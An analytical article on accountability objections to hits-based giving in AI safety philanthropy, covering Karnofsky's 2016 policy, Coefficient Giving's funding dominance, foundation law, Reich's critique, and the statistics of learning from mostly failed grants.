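# Accountability objections to hits-based giving in AI safety philanthropy

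## What is hits-based giving, and who practises it in AI safety?

Hits-based giving is a philanthropic strategy in which a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, because it expects a few very large successes, the hits, to outweigh the failures. Holden Karnofsky set out the policy in April 2016 in *Hits-Based Giving*, an essay for Open Philanthropy, the grantmaking organisation he led at the time. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It became the main private funder of AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing catastrophic harm. Critics object that hits-based giving weakens accountability, because a funder that expects most of its grants to fail may never have to explain its decisions to people who can judge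 them and impose consequences.

### The case for long shots

Karnofsky's argument starts from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an example written for Open Philanthropy, he compares two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (0.1 × 5,000 = 500 for the risky grant), so a funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either. Karnofsky said he was willing to support work more than 90% likely to fail if the payoff was large enough.

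The example is deliberately simple, and he acknowledged that a precise estimate is often out of reach. A funder who made ten of the risky grants, with independent outcomes, would spend $10 million and expect to prevent 5,000 deaths, but would have a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) of preventing none. The comparison also depends on the 10% estimate. If the true probability were 5%, the risky grant would prevent 250 deaths in expectation, half as many as the safe one, and a single failure would look the same at either probability.

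The arithmetic shows only that a long shot can be as good as a sure thing. Karnofsky gave three reasons why a foundation should often favour long shots, starting with the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for agricultural research that many people credit with starting the Green Revolution. According to the writer Jonathan Eig, Katharine McCormick was the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. According to the political scientist Steven Teles, conservative donors in the United States paid for long-term legal projects whose success nobody could predict, and eventually changed the legal profession. Karnofsky chose these cases for the size of their effects, whether or not the effects were good. He argued that a portfolio with one such success and many failures would still do very well per dollar.

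In a footnote he conceded some possibility of survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a strategy only by its successes. But he replied that he had not searched through thousands of names to find these donors, since each would have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists interested in the issue. This answers only part of the objection, because the cost of a hit depends on how many projects fail for each one that succeeds, and nobody knows that number.

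His next argument was about comparative advantage. Foundations usually have less money than governments or investors, but they need not turn a profit or justify their work to a wide audience, so they can support ideas that are unproven, that may take decades, or that only a specialist would recognise as important. Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, has since made the same argument to Stanford PACS, a university centre for the study of philanthropy, saying that governments have to justify their decisions to voters while foundations are free to take risks. The accountability objections start here, because foundations are free to take these risks largely because they don't have to explain themselves.

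Karnofsky's remaining argument was an analogy with venture capital, where investors back many young companies and rely on the few that grow enormous. He cited *Black Swan Farming*, a 2012 essay by the start-up investor Paul Graham. Investors and foundations both have to divide a fixed sum among projects with very different possible outcomes, and Karnofsky thought the differences between them made the approach an even better fit for foundations. But investors get clearer feedback, which makes the approach a worse fit for foundations in at least that respect. A company that makes no profit eventually runs out of money, and an investor who chooses well ends up with more to invest. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) listed "poor feedback loops" among the reasons why philanthropic money is seldom put to its best use.

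### The rules Karnofsky set aside

If a portfolio's value comes from a handful of successes, a rule that would have excluded them does more harm than good, however sensible it is elsewhere. Karnofsky applied this test to ordinary rules of prudence and found seven that failed, which he called "anti-principles".

Open Philanthropy would not require a strong evidence base. Good evidence takes a long, well-funded effort to produce, so ideas that have it have usually attracted other funders already. The organisation would not look for a high probability of success either. It would learn what experts thought without deferring to them, though Karnofsky considered it a bad sign if no expert agreed with an idea. It also would not go out of its way to avoid controversy. The pill was highly controversial when McCormick paid for the research, and Karnofsky thought this was why governments and other funders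 had not supported it.

Karnofsky also gave up the expectation of full written justification. He feared that staff, thinking ahead to the public write-up, would avoid grants when the case was complicated or rested on scattered information that is hard to summarise. Open Philanthropy therefore had staff recommend grants in internal papers, which other people adapted for publication once the decision-makers had approved the basic idea. Karnofsky acknowledged that the write-ups would not always give readers who did not already trust the organisation enough reason to take it at its word.

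The sixth rule concerned conflicts of interest and intellectual "bubbles", closed circles whose members reinforce one another's views. Karnofsky declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding either, because specialists with deep roots in a field tend to be friends with the people best suited to advise them or receive their grants. He himself shared a house with fellow members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. If he had asked his friends not to advise him or seek grants, he would have lost some of the opinions he valued most. He accepted that such ties bring "a greatly elevated risk" of lost objectivity, but reasoned that when very few projects account for most of the impact, turning away ideas from trusted people could do more harm than the bias.

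Last, Karnofsky would not avoid "the superficial appearance — accompanied by some real risk — of being overconfident and underinformed". He pictured the ideal hit as an important idea that most people reject at first and that has little clear evidence behind it. Outsiders would see speculation and a self-reinforcing bubble, and he allowed that they might be right, however hard Open Philanthropy's staff tried to consider other views. A sceptical outsider who looks at a single grant on the day the funder makes it may therefore have no good way to tell a bold judgment from a careless one.

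### Working principles and safeguards

Karnofsky thought people could tell a hits-based funder from an arrogant one, and much of his essay is about how to avoid being arrogant. He first admitted that hits are rare and probably hard to predict, so nobody can say with much confidence which habits produce them. Open Philanthropy would choose problems that were important, neglected by others, and open to progress. For each project, it would consider the best and worst plausible outcomes. Staff would use the worst case to decide how cautiously to approach the project and how much effort to put into considering counterarguments before going ahead.

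Karnofsky wanted decisions to rest with few people, arguing that a compromise among many tends to be defensible but unlikely to be extraordinary. In 2016 he and Tuna had to approve every grant, but he wanted the best-informed staff member in each field to determine most of its strategy and grants, and he planned to relax his own scrutiny as trust grew. Open Philanthropy also preferred to give strong leaders money with few or no strings attached and let them decide how to use it. By September 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant needed active approval from only one person besides the grant investigator, the staff member who examines the proposal.

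Against bias and bubbles he promised several safeguards:

- Staff would always disclose relevant connections to the people making the decision.
- They would seek out other viewpoints, and the best counterarguments they could find, before deciding.
- Key staff would try to understand the most important issues themselves instead of relying on friends and advisers.
- They would ask how their relationships might be distorting their view, and get the opinion of colleagues without such ties.

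The disclosures in this list are made to decision-makers inside the organisation. Open Philanthropy was instead to give the public the main arguments on each side as its staff saw them, the key premises, the process, and some idea of what a reader could do to reach a confident opinion. Karnofsky also promised to communicate doubts openly and to keep to common-sense ethics, including honesty. Since August 2017 the organisation has not written publicly about personal relationships with the groups it works with.

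Most of these safeguards govern what staff think, ask and tell one another. An outsider can check whether staff gave reasons and admitted doubt in a write-up, but has mainly the organisation's word on whether anyone looked hard for the best counterargument.

Karnofsky also hedged the policy. At the end of the same year, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) described "elements of conservatism" in the grantmaking, such as a reluctance to take big, irrevocable decisions without thoughtful analysis and reasonably stable conclusions. He worried that unconventional work might look good to him because he was mistaken in some basic way, and he would have been uncomfortable if the organisation had funded only that work. It therefore divided its money among several worldviews, or sets of moral and factual assumptions. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*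 still describes these as the basis for allocating large sums across causes, which range from proven health charities to AI safety.

### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

The 2016 essay argued partly against the approach Karnofsky himself had taken at GiveWell, which he and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007 and which became known for recommending charities with strong evidence behind them. Tuna and Moskovitz started their foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011. The two organisations formed a partnership, first called GiveWell Labs and later the Open Philanthropy Project, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Alexander Berger, now chief executive of Coefficient Giving, has written in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the aim was to apply GiveWell's concern with cost-effectiveness to areas with less evidence, and to be more open to high-risk, high-reward opportunities.

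Karnofsky left in April 2024. The organisation took its present name on 18 November 2025 to reflect its growing work for donors other than Good Ventures, but kept its policy of hits-based giving. A month later Klemin (2025), in *Coefficient Giving Newsletter*, announced a new explainer on hits-based giving and listed the approach among the concepts "essential to our grantmaking".

AI risk suited the approach unusually well. In his December 2016 post, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, meaning, roughly, AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Berger gave the same reasoning in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, saying that the probability looked low but the outcome would be large enough to justify the attention. The field was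 also neglected, since very few philanthropists took it seriously in 2015, when the grants began. Companies had little reason to fill the gap because, as Coefficient Giving puts it, the rewards for advancing AI come quickly and go to the leading firms, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on others. Requiring strong evidence would have ruled out most of the work, because nobody can run a trial on a catastrophe that has not happened.

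The early grants went mainly to training programmes and young research centres, which had considerable freedom in how to spend the money; OpenAI received $30 million. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger recalls that these grants felt "highly speculative at the time". His favourite example is a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a side project by some students connected with Stanford. The project grew into MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that began with a cohort of five fellows and now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100.

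Berger was sceptical of the AI work at first, but he now regards continued rapid progress as the default. That changes what is risky about the grants. In 2016 the main risk was that AI would not matter within a few decades. Today few in the field doubt that it will, and the open question about any one grant is its counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the money. Berger told Smith that the early bets "look quite prescient". They do look prescient about AI's importance, but it would take separate evidence to show that individual grants made things better.

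### The funders and their size

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for the main funders as of 1 November 2026. Manifund is itself a small funder that runs a platform where people post proposals publicly and donors choose among them. The last row of the table is the sum of the bulletin's figures.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
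| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Long-Term Future Fund / Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
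| BlueDot Impact, GTR AI Safety Fund and Manifund | 6 | 29 |
| Sum | about 566 | about 1,850 |

On these numbers, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the money in 2025. This is rough, because some dollars appear in two rows and many entries are guesses. Coefficient Giving's $409 million also includes a fund for global catastrophic risks in general. It reports a narrower figure for technical AI safety, security and field-building, which was $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and which it expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. Using the $351 million instead gives a 2025 share of 69%, so "about 70%" is a fair summary.

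Coefficient Giving's share for 2026 is much less certain. It falls to 54% if every funder gives what Manifund expects, but $250 million of the expected total would come from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. By the start of November, the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June as nearly final. Without the foundation's grants, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

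Two smaller funders matter more to the accountability debate than their budgets suggest, because they organise their decisions differently. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism and used donors' contributions to make small grants, many to individuals. It gave $5–6 million a year through 2024, then shrank sharply, and in August 2026 it closed and was replaced by the Transformative AI Fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), started in 2019, gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It asks several part-time recommenders (twelve in 2026) to assess the same applicants, which spreads judgment more widely than Karnofsky advised.

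Manifund explicitly uses the language of hits. Its appeal for donations, *Regranting in 2026*, treats a handful of successful grants as enough to show that the whole programme was worthwhile, because hits account for the results. This reasoning holds only if someone has also added up the cost of the other grants and any harm they did.

The funders are not entirely separate. In 2026, Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder of SFF's main round, and according to Manifund he is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the round's recommenders awarded.

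## To whom does a foundation answer, and what exactly do the critics predict?

A funder is only partly accountable if it publishes its reasons but loses nothing when they turn out to be bad, because accountability requires consequences as well as explanations.

### Who can punish a bad decision

Companies answer to customers, who can buy elsewhere, and to investors, who can withdraw their money. Elected officials answer to voters. A charity that raises money from the public answers to its donors, though this check is weaker, because donors pay for services that other people receive and may never learn whether the services worked. Still, such a charity has to shrink if its donors lose confidence, a risk the LTFF faced because it depended on contributions.

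A privately endowed foundation faces none of these checks. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, centred his 2018 book *Just Giving* on this point and summarised the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. Foundations sell nothing and have no competitors, and citizens who dislike what the Gates Foundation does cannot vote Bill Gates out. A foundation also can't count on honest feedback from the organisations it supports, because they want the next grant and have little reason to criticise it.

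Good Ventures fits the description closely. According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page in 2025, Tuna and Moskovitz covered Open Philanthropy's operating costs and most of its grants. The organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now lets other donors support particular funds, and a donor who disapproves of a fund's choices can leave it. But staff wrote in a forum post, *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, that Good Ventures planned to keep increasing its giving. An outside donor's departure would therefore cost the organisation little.

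Coefficient Giving's staff answer to their managers and, through them, to the two donors. The critics complain that nobody outside this chain, including the people a bad grant might harm, can impose consequences.

### What American law requires

US law regulates private foundations more heavily than other charities. The legal scholar Dana Brakman Reiser, also in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, explains the restrictions as an attempt to curb and channel the influence of rich donors. A private foundation has four main kinds of duty:

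- It must file a yearly tax return and let the public see it. The return must identify the foundation's contributors, whose names most other exempt organisations may withhold, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*, a guide from the federal tax authority.
- It must distribute about 5% of the value of its assets each year. ACTEC Foundation's *An Introduction to Private Foundation Excise Taxes* gives the penalty as 30% of any shortfall, rising to 100% if the foundation does not correct it in time.
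- It must avoid "self-dealing", which covers most sales, leases and similar transactions with its own major donors, directors and officers. The IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing* sets the initial tax at 10% of the amount involved for each year, payable by the insider, and 5% for a manager who knowingly takes part. A further tax of 200% can follow if they do not undo the transaction.
- It must not keep too large a stake in any one business, make investments that endanger its charitable purpose, or spend money on lobbying and election campaigns.

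These duties concern where the money goes and who profits from it. Reich points out that a foundation need not evaluate its grants, publish any evaluation it does make, or explain its strategy. It could obey every rule while funding only failures, and its tax return would list the grants without showing that they had failed.

Even these duties apply only in part to Coefficient Giving, because the people who choose the grants work for one legal entity and others pay for them. When Open Philanthropy separated from GiveWell, it became a limited liability company (LLC), which its owners can run almost as they like. Karnofsky (2017) said in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* that this would let staff recommend investments and some political contributions as well as charitable grants. He also said that the company would stop filing nonprofit tax forms, although the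 nonprofits making the grants would continue to file them.

The arrangement survives. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for the LLC, and many of those who evaluate the organisation's impact work for a separate nonprofit. Neither makes grants. The money comes from several other bodies:

- the Good Ventures Foundation, to which the rules for private foundations apply;
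- a public charity, which has lighter duties and need not name its donors;
- a social welfare organisation, a type of nonprofit that may lobby without limit;
- donor-advised funds, which are accounts at public charities from which donors recommend grants.

Tuna chairs the boards of both the LLC and the research nonprofit. She and Moskovitz hold two of the four seats on each.

Brakman Reiser worries that the owners of a philanthropic LLC can close it and take the assets back. That danger is smaller here, since this LLC employs staff and other bodies make the grants. Under this structure, the public can inspect the grants Good Ventures reports on its tax return, but has no legal right to see how the LLC's staff reached their recommendations. Self-dealing rules help little with the conflicts of interest that Karnofsky described in 2016, because a grant to a charity run by an investigator's friend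 is not legally self-dealing.

In 2017 Karnofsky promised to make up for some of this voluntarily, though the promise is not legally binding. He said Open Philanthropy would continue to blog about major decisions, share notes from its conversations, and publish write-ups and updates on many of its grants, including its reservations about them.

### Reich's attack and his defence

Besides secrecy, Reich objects to the power of large foundations. They direct private wealth towards public purposes that the donor chooses, and he thinks this power fits badly with the equal standing of citizens. Taxpayers help fund it through tax breaks for charitable gifts, which by his figures cost the US Treasury more than $50 billion in 2016. But his objection doesn't depend on the subsidy, because the very rich would still have far more influence than anyone else without it.

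He also objects that foundations can last forever and bind later generations to the founder's wishes. This objection applies less to Good Ventures. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually exhaust the fund.

Reich also defends foundations, on the basis of the same freedom from accountability that he criticises, in what he calls the discovery argument. A democracy wants to improve its citizens' lives but often does not know how, and conditions keep changing, so it needs a steady supply of experiments. Politicians have reason to avoid the risky ones, because voters punish waste and want results before the next election. Companies have to show a return. A foundation answers to neither voters nor shareholders and can wait decades, so it can pay for experiments that the others would refuse.

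Reich's model is Andrew Carnegie, who paid for more than 1,500 public libraries between 1911 and 1917 on condition that towns contributed each year, usually 10% of the grant. The programme ended soon afterwards, but citizens valued the libraries enough to make their towns take over the cost. For Reich, a foundation succeeds when its experiment passes this kind of test and a government or the market adopts it.

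Reich's argument is close to Karnofsky's about the comparative advantage of foundations, but it also requires other people to learn from the experiment. The expected value argument requires only that hits occur. A new crop variety feeds people whether or not anyone reviews the grant that paid for it. But a government cannot sensibly adopt a programme whose results nobody has examined, and nobody else can learn from a failure that the funder keeps to itself. Reich therefore wants "demanding social science review, not anecdotal reports from the field", and suggests that large foundations submit their strategies to periodic review by expert peers. He compares foundations to professors with tenure, who are hard to fire but whose work must still pass review by other scholars.

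A hits-based funder might answer that it never claimed to be running experiments for the state, and that saving lives matters more than informing governments. That is a fair reply, but the funder still has to look at its results. Its own case depends on the hits making up for the failures, and it cannot know whether they do without checking both. Checking in private would be enough for the expected value argument, but not for Reich's.

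Discovery also depends on variety. Reich expects many foundations with different donors to try different things, so that one donor's mistake is only one experiment among many. Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding, so other funders have a harder time offsetting its errors.

Some of Reich's critics think he exaggerates the problem. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint*, a reply to an earlier version of his argument, calls the charge of unaccountability "overly formalistic" and compares foundations with federal judges, who never face an election but still respond to public opinion. Informal pressure surely affects foundations, which care about their reputations and need good staff. But the comparison helps foundations less than it seems to, because judges generally have to give public reasons for their decisions and a higher court can usually overturn them, while foundations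 have no equivalent of either check.

Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery* argues that good performance only partly makes up for the harm that plutocratic institutions do to a democracy. On that view, no evidence about grants, not even a perfect record of hits, could settle the objection, because it concerns who has the right to choose rather than the quality of the choices.

### What the founders promised

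The people who built Open Philanthropy started out as critics of secretive foundations. In its first year GiveWell (2007) attacked large foundations on its blog for making multimillion-dollar decisions while keeping their data and reasoning confidential. It justified its own openness on the grounds that its staff could always be wrong, however much they learned, so they wanted as many people as possible to join the conversation.

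GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, inherited this attitude. *Accountability in Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2012) lists accountability among GiveWell Labs' five main criteria for choosing projects. Karnofsky was willing to fund a project that might fail, but considered it very important to "recognize, document, publicly discuss, and learn from" any failure. He thought it should be common practice for funders to declare in advance how they would judge whether a project had gone as hoped.

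Karnofsky's example was the common hope in foreign aid that a government will eventually take over a project from the charity that started it. VillageReach, the charity to which GiveWell directed the most money in 2010, at first paid for its whole project and expected the government to adopt the model. The plan failed, and VillageReach began asking governments to share the cost from the start. Karnofsky found little evidence about which kinds of project had survived through a government takeover, and most of the funders he spoke to had no clear sense of their own record.

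Two years later, in *Challenges of Transparency*, Karnofsky (2014) had more sympathy for them. He explained that writing honestly about a grant also means writing about the organisation that received it, and a funder that embarrasses its grantees may drive good ones away. GiveWell therefore let organisations comment on drafts and withdraw information, and was generally reluctant to publish anything that made a grantee highly uncomfortable. A page could take weeks or months to appear. Karnofsky still thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, partly because writing exposed mistakes in his team's thinking, but he said he would seriously consider giving up the emphasis on transparency if he came to believe this would do more good.

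By 2016 he had dropped the expectation of full written justification, one of the anti-principles. This was a retreat from the 2012 post in one respect, since outsiders would learn less about why a grant had seemed a good idea. But the 2012 post was mostly about what happens after a grant, and none of the seven anti-principles permits a funder to stop recording failures or to decide afterwards what would count as success. If anything, a funder that explains less beforehand has more reason to check its results later, because the results are then the main thing an outsider can judge. The founders' own early standard is therefore fair to apply to the AI safety grants.

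### Five predictions

Each of the main objections implies a prediction that an outsider could check against the record. If a funder expects most grants to fail, and nobody can penalise it for failures, its staff have little incentive to carry out retrospective evaluations, which compare what a grant achieved with what they expected. If they didn't write down goals in advance, they can call whatever went well the hit. Tolerance of failure may also lead a grant investigator to stop asking questions early, since a large possible payoff seems to excuse leaving some unanswered. And if staff rely on personal trust where evidence is thin, the people they already know will have an advantage.

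The remaining prediction is that a funder that treats every disappointing grant as a harmless miss would overlook grants that do harm. In Karnofsky's simple example, the worst outcome of a risky grant was that it achieved nothing. A grant in AI safety can do worse if it pays for capabilities work, which is research that makes AI systems more powerful.

A failed grant is not evidence for any of the five predictions, because the policy's defenders expect failures too. If a funder has published no reviews, that is only weak evidence that its staff carried out none, though it does show that outsiders could not learn from them. Karnofsky found in 2012 that funders in general knew little about their own records, so a poor record at a hits-based funder might reflect the freedom that all foundations have. To blame hits-based giving in particular, a critic would need to show that hits-based funders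 do worse than other funders, or that staff used the policy to justify the lapse.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The funder seldom looks back at its grants. | Few large grants receive a retrospective evaluation, or staff pick which ones to review after seeing how they turned out. | Staff regularly review a fair sample, failures included, publish what they find, and change later grants as a result. |
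| The funder defines success afterwards. | Grant records contain no goals or forecasts, and later claims of success cite results that nobody had mentioned. | Staff record dated forecasts before the grant, score them later, and report the ones they got wrong. |
| The funder makes large grants after slight inquiry. | Investigators spend little more effort on large or dangerous grants than on small ones, and miss problems that a routine check would have found. | Effort rises with the size and possible harm of a grant, and outside reviewers with the same information mostly agree with the decision. |
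| Money is concentrated among the funder's associates. | Applicants with personal ties to staff do better than equally strong strangers, and staff with such ties help to decide. | Equally strong strangers do as well, and staff with ties step out of the decision. |
| Harm goes unexamined. | Some grants plausibly speed up dangerous AI development, and the funder's reviews ignore this or do not exist. | The funder looks for harm before and after a grant, publishes its findings, and changes course when it finds any. |

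## Can a funder learn anything when most of its grants are expected to fail?

One failed grant is almost no evidence of how well a hits-based funder chooses, but a long run of failures is stronger evidence. Even a funder that misses nine times in ten should succeed occasionally, so the longer it goes without a hit, the harder it is to believe that it chooses well.

### How fast the misses add up

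Suppose, using invented figures, that a good funder has a 10% chance of a hit with each grant and a poor funder has a 2% chance. Suppose also that outcomes are independent and everyone can recognise a hit. The probability of making 20 grants without a hit is then 0.9²⁰, or 0.122, for the good funder and 0.98²⁰, or 0.668, for the poor one. The poor funder is therefore about 5.5 times as likely to have no hits after 20 grants.

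Under Bayes' rule, an observer should multiply their starting odds by this ratio. Someone who began undecided should now put the odds at 5.5 to 1 that the funder is poor, a probability of about 85%. Someone who began at 4 to 1 in the funder's favour should think it only slightly more likely to be poor than good. After 50 grants without a hit, the ratio is about 71 to 1, and both observers should be fairly sure that the funder is poor.

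Learning from misses is slow compared with ordinary grantmaking. Suppose one funder of proven programmes succeeds with 80% of its grants and another with 50%. Two failures in a row shift the odds towards the weaker funder by a factor of 6.25, which is slightly more than the shift from 20 misses in the hits-based case. Hits are much stronger evidence than misses, because a good hits-based funder is five times as likely as a poor one to produce a hit with any given grant. A single hit therefore cancels about 19 misses.

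Learning is even slower if observers fail to recognise some of the hits. The table shows the results when they recognise all, 30%, or none of them.

| Share of hits recognised | Good funder's chance of no recognised hit in 50 grants | Poor funder's chance of the same | Shift towards "poor" after 20 blanks | Shift towards "poor" after 50 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.005 | 0.364 | 5.5 to 1 | 71 to 1 |
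| 30% | 0.218 | 0.740 | 1.6 to 1 | 3.4 to 1 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | none | none |

Tolerating failure slows learning, but observers can still learn if they recognise some of the hits. If they recognise 30% of them, they would need about 174 grants with no visible hit to learn as much as they would from 50 if they could see every hit. If they recognise none, both funders will have a blank record, and no number of grants will tell them apart.

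The assumption that grants succeed or fail independently also matters, because many AI safety grants share a premise, such as a view about which kinds of AI system will be dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that the premise is false, and that every grant fails if it is. If every hit would be visible, fifty misses shift the odds only about 1.4 to 1 towards the poor funder. They are stronger evidence against the premise, since an observer who began undecided about both the funder and the premise should now think the premise false by about 5.4 to 1.

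### Why a portfolio's average misleads

The calculation treats every hit as the same size, but real hits vary enormously. According to Fortune's *For startups, there's more than just hits and misses* (2010), many start-up investments fall between total busts and Google-sized wins. Their returns resemble a power law, a heavy-tailed distribution in which larger outcomes are steadily rarer but the largest still account for much of the total.

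*What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital* (Othman, 2020) estimated the power-law curve for returns on early-stage AngelList investments and found an exponent of about 2.3. At that exponent, investments that return at least 20 times their cost are about 40% as common as those that return at least 10 times. If the exponent were below 2, the expected value would not be finite, and the average return of a growing portfolio would never converge. At 2.3 the expected value is finite, but averages approach it very slowly.

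If grants followed this curve exactly, the best one in every thousand would supply about 20% of all the value. A funder that made 100 grants would have less than a 10% chance of including one of them. Most funders' average results would therefore understate how well they chose, and a few would greatly overstate it. Nobody knows the right exponent for AI safety grants. But Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving assumes that a few successes dominate, and the average is unreliable whenever that is true.

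Othman also found that a venture fund has to be in the top quarter to beat the early-stage market as a whole. The other three-quarters may not have chosen badly, because if every investor picked at random from the same power law, with an exponent of 2.3, roughly three-quarters of large portfolios would still fall below the expected value.

A firm's record can depend heavily on one or two choices. In *Black Swan Farming*, the essay Karnofsky cited, Graham (2012) estimated that the companies funded by his firm, Y Combinator, were worth about $10 billion in total. Two of them, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three-quarters of that. Without those two, the average value per company would have been about a quarter as high, even though Graham's judgment of every other company would have been the same.

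### What venture capitalists can see

Venture investments fail about as often as Karnofsky's comparison suggests. Levine (2019), in *The Markets Are Great . . . but Venture Outcomes Haven’t Changed Much*, describes data from the investment firm Correlation Ventures on more than 21,000 financings between 2004 and 2013. Almost two-thirds lost money, and about 4% returned more than ten times the investment. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, examined American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times the investment produced about half of the gross returns.

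The investors were also poor at predicting their own hits. Kerr and his co-authors compared the scores that partners at one large, successful firm gave companies when they first invested with the eventual returns, and found a correlation of only 0.1. The data cover only companies that the firm chose to fund, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting hopeless ones. But the result is a reason for funders to check how their grants turned out rather than rely on how confident the grant investigator was at the start.

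Andrew Chen, an investor, reports that good and outstanding venture funds lose money on about the same share of their investments, but the outstanding funds have much bigger winners. Andreessen Horowitz's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* reports that, among investments that returned more than ten times their cost, the average return was around 20 times for good funds and almost 70 times for great ones. Both sources come from investors, and firms that hope for big winners have an interest in this conclusion. Still, a critic who only counts a foundation's failed grants is using a measure that would probably not distinguish a good venture fund from a great one.

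Investors can recognise their hits because outsiders eventually set a price, when another company buys the start-up or it lists its shares on a stock exchange. That price does not depend on what the first backers think of the start-up. In Kerr and colleagues' best-known example, Sequoia paid $12.5 million in 1999 for a stake in Google that was worth over $4 billion by the time Sequoia sold it in 2005. Investors can also see the hits they turned down. Bessemer Ventures, which passed on Google, publishes a list of such mistakes. But a foundation that rejects a good proposal may never learn that it was good, especially if the applicant then gives up the idea.

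Even investors, who can judge results by prices, need a long time to tell skill from luck. *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance* (Korteweg and Sørensen, 2017) found that firms do differ in skill. Across private equity, which includes venture capital, the top quarter of firms had expected returns 7 to 8 percentage points a year above the bottom quarter. But luck drove most of the variation among venture firms, and an investor would need to see 25 or more past funds to identify a top-quarter venture firm with reasonable certainty. A firm that raised a new fund every three years would take about 75 years to build that record. A foundation has worse information, so it would be unfair to expect it to know within a decade whether it is good at picking grants.

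Venture capitalists partly get around this problem by investing in stages. Kerr and his co-authors give the example of a project that costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected payoff is $100, so an investor who had to pay the full cost at the start would refuse. Suppose a test has a 10% chance of a positive result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. The project would then have an expected value of $890 after its cost, so the investor should be willing to pay up to $89 for the test (10% of $890).

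A foundation can test a project by making a small first grant and renewing it if the project goes well. This helps only if early progress is evidence of eventual success. If a positive result left the chance of success at 1%, the project would still lose $10 on average, and the money spent on the test would be wasted.

An investor who relies on tests may also come to prefer projects that are easy to test. In *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018) found that as early experiments became cheaper, venture capital moved towards projects whose prospects become clear quickly. Complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less, received a smaller share. A foundation that insisted on rapid feedback might likewise move away from the slow, uncertain work that Karnofsky thought foundations were best placed to support.

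### A catastrophe that does not happen

An AI safety funder has no equivalent of a sale to show that a grant succeeded. It ultimately wants to prevent a catastrophe, but if none occurs, its grants may not be the reason. The danger may have been smaller than the funder believed, AI companies may have taken precautions for commercial reasons, governments may have stepped in, or everyone may have been lucky.

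Even the final outcome would be weak evidence of whether a funder's grants worked. Suppose, to use more invented figures, that the grants either left the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or reduced it to 9%. A reduction of one percentage point would be an enormous hit. But the probability of avoiding catastrophe would be 0.91 if the grants worked and 0.90 if they didn't, so a safe outcome would shift the odds in their favor by only 1.01 to 1. A catastrophe would be slightly stronger evidence, at 1.1 to 1 against the grants, but there might be no survivors to learn from it. It is also impossible to rerun history without the grants and compare the results.

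Slow feedback also makes learning harder. On the 20-year horizon that Karnofsky had in mind in 2016, a funder might not be able to properly judge a grant made that year until 2036 or later. By then, the staff who learn from a mistake are unlikely to be the ones who made it.

### Papers, rules and people

Funders learn so little from the final outcome that they have to look for earlier signs of progress. An AI company may use a technique from a paper the funder paid for, a government may adopt a rule that a grantee proposed, or graduates of a training programme may find jobs in the field. These signs are useful because a project that nobody uses or notices has probably not reduced the risk by much. But all of them can also appear when a grant has achieved nothing of value.

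A company may adopt a technique because it makes a product more reliable or easier to sell, and the technique may do little about the dangers that worried the funder. The company's own researchers might also have found it a few months later. To count the paper as a hit, the funder would need evidence that the technique reduced a serious risk and that the grant sped up its discovery enough to matter.

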